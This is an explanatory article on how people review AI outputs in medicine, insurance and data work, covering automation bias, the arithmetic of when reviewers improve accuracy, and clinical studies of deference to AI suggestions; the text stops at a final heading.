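# Human review of AI decisions in medicine, business and data processing

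## What human review of an AI system is

In human review of an AI system, a person examines the system's output and can accept, change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals use human review for diagnoses, insurers for claims, and data companies for the labels and records that other software depends on. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override. Researchers and lawmakers often prefer the broader term "human oversight", which also includes people who may never review individual cases, such as an engineer who monitors error rates or a hospital committee that decides which patients the software covers.

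Human review of AI systems varies considerably between settings. For example, a radiologist opens the head CT scan of a patient who fell that morning. Software has already marked a small region near the skull and given a probability that it is a bleed. The radiologist has a few minutes to examine the whole scan before signing a report.

An insurance reviewer has a queue of claims that a model recommends denying. Each claim comes with a short explanation, such as "not medically necessary", and a button that confirms the denial. The reviewer can also take the time to open the patient's file.

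A data worker checks the supplier, date and total that a model has read from scanned invoices. On other days the worker confirms or corrects labels the model has put on photographs. Nearly all of the labels are right, which is part of what makes checking them difficult.

The data worker processes data in the everyday sense, which covers labelling, extraction (pulling fields out of documents) and record checking (comparing an entry with its source). European data protection law uses the term more broadly, for almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing or deleting it. The hospital and the insurer are therefore processing data too, while a worker who labels photographs of empty warehouse shelves does so only in the everyday sense. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal information,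 notes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that the data protection rules for those institutions apply to any system that processes personal data, whether or not it automates a decision.

### The review step

Review starts from what the system shows the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the radiologist's, in which the tool highlights suspect regions of a head scan and gives a probability score for haemorrhage. The insurance model gives a recommendation and a reason, and the invoice model enters a value in a box. The EDPS recommends adding a confidence score and a plain-language summary of the reasoning.

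The EDPS explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system that only makes suggestions has usually already determined which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. When the insurance reviewer receives a recommended denial, the software has already selected some records and left out others, and the reviewer sees the result of that process.

Reviewers differ in what they can see besides the AI's output. A radiologist has the scan itself and can read it independently of the software. A data worker may see the full invoice or only a cropped strip around the total, in which case a total taken from the wrong line can look correct. Gaube and colleagues observe that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. However, the EDPS also wants screens to mask sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need.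 Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what a reviewer needs, and that guess is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, the reviewer's powers include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, and interrupting it with a stop button or something similar. But reviewers need more than permission to intervene. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a person's capability to intervene, which includes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, from whether intervening is feasible at that moment, given the effort, time and cost. The insurance reviewer may have full authority to pay a claim but lack the twenty minutes needed to justify it. The EDPS notes that people may also hold back from an override for fear that the system will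 later prove to have been right.

Last, the organisation keeps some record. The EDPS wants it to log and analyse every override, and to audit a sample of decision logs (10%, for example) that includes different types of outcome. The sample is needed because the override log leaves out wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. The record also has to include the original output. If the hospital stores only the radiologist's signed report, no one can tell afterwards what the software proposed or whether the radiologist changed it.

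### Approval, monitoring and command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list three ways for people to oversee an AI system: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates each with examples from clinical research.

In the simplest form of human-in-the-loop review, a person approves an AI system's output before it is acted on. For example, an AI system screens candidates for a clinical trial, and a researcher checks its selections against each patient's health, history and other medicines. The radiologist works this way, and so does the insurance reviewer, as long as the reviewer confirms every denial before it goes out.

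With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example is software that processes reports of non-serious adverse events (medical problems that arise during a trial) and passes a report to a person when the codes do not match or the event may have been serious. A data company does the same when it files most extracted invoices automatically and sends the doubtful ones to its workers. This saves a lot of labour but depends heavily on the system's ability to recognise doubtful cases. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a common mistake about oversight. A system may even register high uncertainty and still proceed, because nobody built a way for it to pass the case to a person.

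Command is control over the system's rules and use, including what it is for, which cases it handles and when to switch it off. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects predictions of safety risks in a trial, which is hard to tell apart from approval before action. In clearer examples from Gaube and colleagues, a radiology governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, or a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has gone wrong and reports the fault to the vendor.

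One person can hold more than one of these positions, and the links between them matter. An insurance reviewer who has overturned the same kind of denial forty times has found a fault in the model. Overturning another one doesn't repair the fault, so someone with command needs to know about it.

Arrangements for human review also differ in timing. The EDPS says review during operation may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. An insurer can reverse a denial a month later, but by then the patient may have gone without the treatment.

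None of these labels determines who actually makes the decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. The extreme case is nominal review, which exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

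### Why have a person there

The most common reason for human review is to catch errors. Gaube and colleagues define oversight by this purpose and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They describe increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: a person takes over when the system fails, a person identifies wrong outputs while the system is running, or the person and the system together do better than either would alone. But the EDPS says that a system that needs frequent correction to avoid harm has a design fault, and that the organisation should not deploy it until it has dealt with the risk.

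A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. For example, a radiologist reviewing software's analysis of a scan may have talked to the doctor who examined the patient. The EDPS gives the example of a system that assesses welfare claims. An applicant's income records may conflict with the income they declared, or their hardship may not appear in any document. A reviewer who can phone the applicant may be able to resolve such cases. This reason for human review applies only when the reviewer has a source of information outside the system and the time to use it. An insurance reviewer who reads only the file the model used may still catch a mistake but adds no new facts.

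Finally, people want someone to be answerable. A family that asks why a bleed went unnoticed expects a doctor to explain, and nobody can discipline software. This motive is old. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that people would stay involved in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. It is also the easiest of the three motives to abuse. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the machine takes the blame for a failure that began in the machine. A signature on a report shows whom to blame, but not whether the signer had any real chance to decide otherwise.

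One of these reasons can weaken while another still holds. If the invoice model is more accurate than the people who check it, the case for using them to catch errors is weaker, but a customer with a wrong bill still wants a person to answer for it.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

All of this assumes that reviewers still judge for themselves after seeing the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

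Relying too much on an automated system produces two kinds of error, which Skitka calls commission and omission in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist reports a bleed because the software marked one, although the scan shows a harmless calcification. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the radiologist misses a bleed on the other side of the head because the software did not mark it.

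Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. An insurance reviewer could avoid underreliance by confirming every AI denial, or overreliance by overturning every denial, without reviewing any of them. Underreliance often follows false alarms, because people who have checked twenty false warnings tend to dismiss the next one.

Both words describe what happened without specifying the cause. A data worker who lets a wrong total through may have trusted the model, been tired, or seen the error and not dared to change it. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to "over-reliance" because, they argue, the word suggests a diagnosis and leads organisations to choose retraining or new procedures that do not address all the causes.

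### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in process plants and cockpits. She pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills needed to take over if they don't use them.

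In the 1990s, aviation researchers measured how well people notice the failures of automated systems. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently. Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight with 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid, which gave no prompt on six events and wrong instructions on six others. When the aid gave no prompt, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average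 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right. Over all 100 events, they still did better than the unaided students, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

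## When a reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A person who reviews AI output can correct some of its mistakes but also change some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Review makes decisions more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. An automated aid had a similarly mixed effect on the students in Skitka's flight simulation, who missed problems they would probably have noticed without it but still did better overall.

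### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose a model recommends paying or denying insurance claims, and a reviewer checks every recommendation. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The errors left after review are the wrong recommendations that the reviewer let through, plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled:

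final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate is e. Review therefore helps only if e·c, the errors removed, exceeds (1 − e)·f, the errors added. This happens when the AI's error rate is above f/(c + f), the break-even point.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the model's wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones. If the model is wrong on 10% of claims, the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and introduces 27 new ones, which leaves 77 errors, or 7.7%. If the insurer switches to a model that is wrong on only 2% of claims, the same reviewer corrects 10 of the 20 errors and introduces about 29. That leaves 39 errors, or 3.9%, almost twice as many as the model would have made alone. This reviewer reduces errors only when the model is wrong on more than about 5.7% of claims.

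The better model gives an equally skilled reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to override by mistake. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 of the model's errors would add 29 new ones, so the insurer would gain more from reducing wrongful overrides than from asking reviewers to be more vigilant. In practice, the catch rate may also fall as the model improves, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare and because the AI's answer influences their own.

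The formula also works for outputs with many possible values, as long as c counts only errors that the reviewer corrects. If a data worker notices a wrong invoice total but replaces it with another wrong total, the error does not count toward c.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer can most easily catch an AI's error on a case that the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. The number of such cases depends on error correlation, or how far the person and the AI go wrong on the same cases. Write e_H for the person's unaided error rate, e_M for the AI's error rate and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The chance that both are wrong on a given case is:

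e_H·e_M + ρ√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M))

Suppose a radiologist and a piece of software each misjudge 10% of scans. Out of 1,000 scans, the software gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist would have read 90 of those 100 correctly without help. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that number drops to 45. The radiologist would also have misread the other 55 without help, but may still notice something odd about the software's answer. Errors tend to coincide when the radiologist and the software depend on the same poor evidence, such as a blurred scan.

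Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, examined how this affects the value of a second opinion. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, taking into account how confident each party was. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, but around 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. (These figures describe confidence in the possible labels, so they do not fit directly into the formula above.)

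Because people and networks differed in this way, a person could gain more from being paired with a network than with a second person, even if the network was less accurate than people. But a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that with no correlation at all, the allowable gap in accuracy would be wider but would still be limited.

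Adding people's confidence to the statistical model also improved the combined answers, particularly on the most distorted photographs, even though people rated it only as low, medium or high. A screen that offers only "confirm" and "override" doesn't record how confident the reviewer is.

### Who should win a disagreement

When a radiologist and an AI disagree, the hospital usually has no statistical model to settle the matter, so the radiologist decides without knowing which of them is right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out what has to happen for a person and an AI together to perform better than either alone, which researchers call synergy or complementarity.

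When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Assume that nobody changes an answer on which they agree. Synergy then requires the person to be right in most of the disagreements where the person's answer prevails, and the AI to be right in most of those where its answer prevails. If the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy requires only that the person's overrides be right more often than wrong, which is the same condition as e·c > (1 − e)·f.

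Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's output and gave a final answer. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians' unaided error rate | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Break-even AI error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
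| Knee MRI | 23.7% | 19.8% | 66% | 20.0% | 23% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 40.7% | 30.0% | 29% | 17.3% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 27.0% | 16.5% | 49% | 16.3% | 25% | 22.1% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 22.3% | 19.2% | 39% | 9.9% | 20% | 19.7% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 17.4% | 20.0% | 63% | 10.4% | 14% | 15.8% |
| Spinal X-rays | 21.2% | 22.2% | 86% | 11.2% | 11% | 11.8% |
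| Colorectal endoscopy | 23.1% | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 12% | 19.8% |

The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven data sets. But they were more accurate than the AI alone in only the last three data sets in the table, which are also the only three in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI without its help.

The knee MRI and colorectal results show that having a reviewer whose errors are independent of the AI's is not enough to make decisions more accurate. The radiologists' unaided errors on the knee scans were almost unrelated to the AI's (a correlation of about 0.04), and they caught two thirds of its mistakes. But they also overrode a fifth of its correct answers, so they made more errors than the AI alone. In the colorectal study the correlation was higher, at about 0.36, and the endoscopists caught only 42% of the AI's mistakes. They were still more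 accurate than the AI alone because they rarely overrode it when it was right.

The counts from the four failures fit underreliance better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In all four data sets, clinicians stuck to a wrong answer of their own against a correct AI at least five times as often as they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. A more accurate AI is right in a larger share of disagreements, so people who usually keep their own answer lose more by doing so. Having to commit to an answer first may have made these clinicians more stubborn than usual. Five of the seven data sets also used a simulated AI, and both data sets with a real one were successes.

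### Two standards of success

In the knee MRI study, the radiologists made slightly fewer errors with AI than they had unaided, but more than the AI would have made alone, so whether review "worked" depends on the comparison. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* says that people with AI should, at a minimum, do no worse than people without it. Outperforming the AI alone is a more demanding standard.

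Each standard suits a different practical question. A hospital that will have a radiologist read every scan regardless needs to know whether the software makes the radiologist better or worse, so it should compare the result with the radiologist's unaided performance. A data company that could file its invoices automatically should compare the result with the AI alone to learn whether paying people to check the invoices reduces errors.

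Reviewed decisions can also be more accurate than the AI's alone but less accurate than the reviewer's alone. Suppose a radiologist working alone misjudges 5% of scans, the software misjudges 20%, and the radiologist reviewing the software misjudges 8%. Review has removed most of the software's errors, but patients were better off before the hospital bought the software. The break-even formula doesn't show this because it compares the reviewed result only with the AI's.

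When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can beat their own unaided accuracy by accepting everything the AI suggests. *Three Challenges* points out that this raises the question of why the person is there at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. The person's contribution can be very small. Skitka's students averaged less than one more correct response out of 100 than they would have given by following their aid blindly.

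### What happens on average

Seven data sets are too few to show how often people improve on a capable AI's results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. It measured differences with Hedges' g, in which 1 means a gap of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it.

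Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). On average, then, the combinations comfortably met the minimum standard but not the demanding one.

The same researchers had found this pattern before. Their 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. It found that people working with AI had a gain of 0.64 over people alone, but a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the person and the AI. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. In the 2024 analysis, the combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. It also fell short in decision-making tasks and did better in tasks that involved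 creating content.

In the 2026 data, the strongest predictor was again whether the person or the AI was better alone. People gained a lot over working alone when the AI was better, but not when they were. The 2024 result seems to be the opposite because it used a different comparison. A strong AI can help an unaided person a lot, but it leaves a reviewer little to add. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, where most human review takes place.

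Results were also better against both standards when people and the AI handled different parts of the work. People recruited through online crowdwork sites benefited less than others. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained its output, but this doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because an explanation that only persuaded people to follow an AI more accurate than they are would have the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues examined these features one at a time and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they treat the findings as ideas for future experiments.

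AI agents did almost all of the work on the 2026 analysis. They started with 1,759 records, followed citations to another 15,495, selected 2,403 papers from their abstracts and accepted 420 after reading the full text. They then extracted the figures, and they repeat the process on a schedule as new studies appear. The meta-analysis is itself an example of human review, because the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model checked another 30 per stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the decisions are correct.

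The evidence has other weaknesses. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Without the outliers, the shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The main weakness is that the results vary greatly and mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the average can't predict what will happen in a particular radiology department. But the average is a good reason for the department to test the software alone before assuming that a reviewer improves on it.

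### When the AI is far ahead

On some tasks, AI is now much more accurate than the people who might review its decisions. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases that were more ordinary, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

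In the simulation that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case file. If the file contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. A separate judge then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

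Most of the system's lead came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases. MAI-DxO, which has the model play a panel of doctors who debate the diagnosis, added about four percentage points and made the tests cheaper. A hospital could therefore face a similar gap with a general-purpose model.

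The physicians in this comparison competed with the system and did not review its answers, but their results suggest how hard reviewing would be. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, then in 1,000 of the difficult cases the AI would get 168 wrong, and a physician working alone would get about 61 of those right. The AI would get the other 832 right, and the physician alone would get about 532 of those wrong. Even if the physician corrected all 61 errors, overriding the AI on more than 61 of the 532 cases, or about 11%, would make the results worse. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because recognising that a proposed diagnosis is wrong can be easier than finding the right one. Still, a physician who always trusted their own first diagnosis over the AI's would do a lot of harm.

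The gap would presumably be smaller if the reviewers were specialists or medical teams, who UA.News notes usually handle cases this complex. The study included neither. For the emergency cases, some of the recorded diagnoses may be unreliable. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 diagnoses from the wider collection and corrected 13. If those 71 are typical, a fair number of the answers used for scoring may be wrong, and some of the AI's apparent errors may be correct answers.

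Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the cases came from real emergency department patients. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use it alongside their normal care.

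### What accuracy comparisons leave out

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI work from the same material, so the results don't measure the benefit of other information a reviewer might have. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. Such knowledge raises the catch rate and makes the reviewer's errors less like the AI's.

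Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. With the 2% model described earlier, the reviewer corrected 10 errors and added 29. If the 10 were missed brain bleeds and the 29 were unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital would accept the exchange. Review is worthwhile in this example if each error it removes does at least three times as much harm as each one it adds. It would do more harm than good if an insurance reviewer corrected 10 overpayments and wrongly denied 29 people their treatment. Review also takes time. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that research on complementarity treats negligible and large gains as equivalent and ignores the effort each requires.

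A reviewer can also help with cases unlike those in the test. Libnanews notes that the MAI-DxO study drew its emergency cases from patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out people who went straight to intensive care. A data company may measure its model's error rate at 2% on last year's invoices and conclude, correctly, that its checkers do more harm than good. If a large supplier then changes its invoice layout and the error rate on the new invoices rises to 10%, the same checkers become useful, but the company may not notice the change for some time. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people can calculate accuracy only once they know the right answers, and that it may not hold after an update to the system.

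A reviewer who makes decisions less accurate on average can also make them more accurate for a group of cases in which the model errs often. Suppose the insurer's 2% model makes 9 errors on 900 routine claims and 11 errors on 100 claims from people with rare diseases. If the same reviewer as before checked all 1,000 claims, about 39 errors would remain, compared with 20 if the reviewer checked none. If the reviewer checked only the 100 claims from people with rare diseases, about 17 would remain.

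## How an AI suggestion sways the person checking it

In Campagner and colleagues' study, clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Most real systems show their output first, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). That order gives the AI more chance to influence the person checking it.

A radiologist might open a screening mammogram that contains a small tumour and see that the software has marked nothing. On the usual account of automation bias, the radiologist starts by assuming the breast is normal, searches the image less thoroughly than they otherwise would, and then trusts the software over any faint doubt of their own. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do worse when an AI's output is wrong, but it is harder to establish how much each step contributes.

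### The suggestion becomes a starting point

Physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* described two ways of using a decision-support system. Some started from its recommendation when forming their own judgement. Many others preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. These accounts reflect what physicians believe they do, which may differ from what they do in practice.

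In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

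The radiologists' ratings clearly moved with the suggestions. But the radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. They might also have made some of the errors without the suggestions.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which physicians could see the AI's suggested diagnosis with consultations in which the AI ran in the background and its suggestion was hidden. When the visible suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the hidden suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%).

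Most of the agreement with the wrong AI may therefore have come from error correlation rather than the AI's influence. The remaining gap of about 16 percentage points estimates how much more often physicians chose the wrong answer because they saw the AI's suggestion. It was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), so the true effect could be large or absent.

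In a recent experiment, Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. The surgeons could somewhat tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not nearly well enough to serve as a safety check. Some of the 43 may still have been lines they would have chosen themselves.

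AI suggestions can also lead surgeons to make safer choices. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose incision lines for stomach operations with and without AI assistance, and three experts scored the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). With the AI, the odds of an unsafe line were about a quarter of what they were without it.

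### The search gets shorter

Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence on whether people look less carefully when AI assists them. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined 60 mammograms. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial AI software. The researchers had chosen a set on which the software often erred, missing the cancer in 14 cases and raising a false alarm in another 14.

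On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Their eyes also fixated less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who conclude that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area and so missed lesions.

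The study found that the fixation rate fell by about 6% and detection by almost half, but the link between the two is an inference. Even a small reduction in searching could lead readers to miss tumours if the lost glances would have landed on them. But readers may also have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds could explain part of the difference.

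Readers were less likely to raise a false alarm when they used the software, even on mammograms where it had wrongly marked something. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on those mammograms. The software's suspicion scores may explain this seemingly odd result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the software. A low score on a worrying area may have reassured the others.

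When readers used the software, they missed more of the cancers that the software had missed and raised fewer false alarms of their own. Greater reluctance to call women back would also produce both changes, even if the readers searched as thoroughly as before.

Narrowing the search is also part of how the software helps. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. But when the software misses a tumour, it leads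 the radiologist to spend less time on the area where the tumour is.

### Confidence moves towards the machine

If a radiologist notices a faint shadow in an area the software left unmarked, they have to decide whether to trust their own eyes or the software.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found that clinicians can doubt wrong advice and still accept it. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short written cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong in 11 of them. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

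After each case, the clinicians learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they gained or lost points for their decision. Even though the recommendations were wrong more than half the time, average trust fell by only about half a point over the whole series, and the decline appeared in just one of the two sets of cases.

Vinas and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether physicians would learn from evidence against an AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians believed that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

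The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. Another 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They had accepted the false classification and also come to believe that the drug worked.

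Following a wrong classification can create evidence that seems to support it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who looked only at which patients recovered would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. Judging the drug also required untreated patients, and the average physician left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

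Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so following it was a reasonable way to start. But deference is easier to justify for the treatment decisions than for the ratings, because the physicians had just seen the results of the drug they were rating.

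The first group of physicians still gave the AI an average reliability score of 3.65 out of 5 after all 60 patients, but those who scored it higher did not follow its classification more closely. Together with Choudhury's results, this suggests that asking reviewers how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict what they will do with its output.

In January 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave distinguished between offloading a task and surrendering the judgement. A radiologist who has software measure a tumour, and then considers whether the measurement makes sense, has offloaded a task. One who adopts the software's diagnosis without forming a view of it has surrendered the judgement. An organisation's records would show an accepted output in both cases, but only the first radiologist has much chance of noticing when the output is wrong.

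Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to control whether a chatbot gave right or wrong answers. Across three experiments and 9,593 trials, 1,372 people worked on short reasoning puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, and those with the chatbot could choose whether to consult it. In the first experiment, people with a correct chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one, while people with a faulty chatbot were about 15 points less accurate. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. People performed better when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, but a faulty chatbot still hurt their performance. These experiments give better evidence of a shift in confidence than the clinical ones do, although solving a puzzle takes far less expertise than reading a mammogram.

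People may defer to any adviser in this way, human or machine. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, physicians received advice on eight cases. Humans wrote all of it, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate regardless of its supposed source. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with the general public, in which they did not present the classification as an AI's work.

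### Physicians trained to question AI

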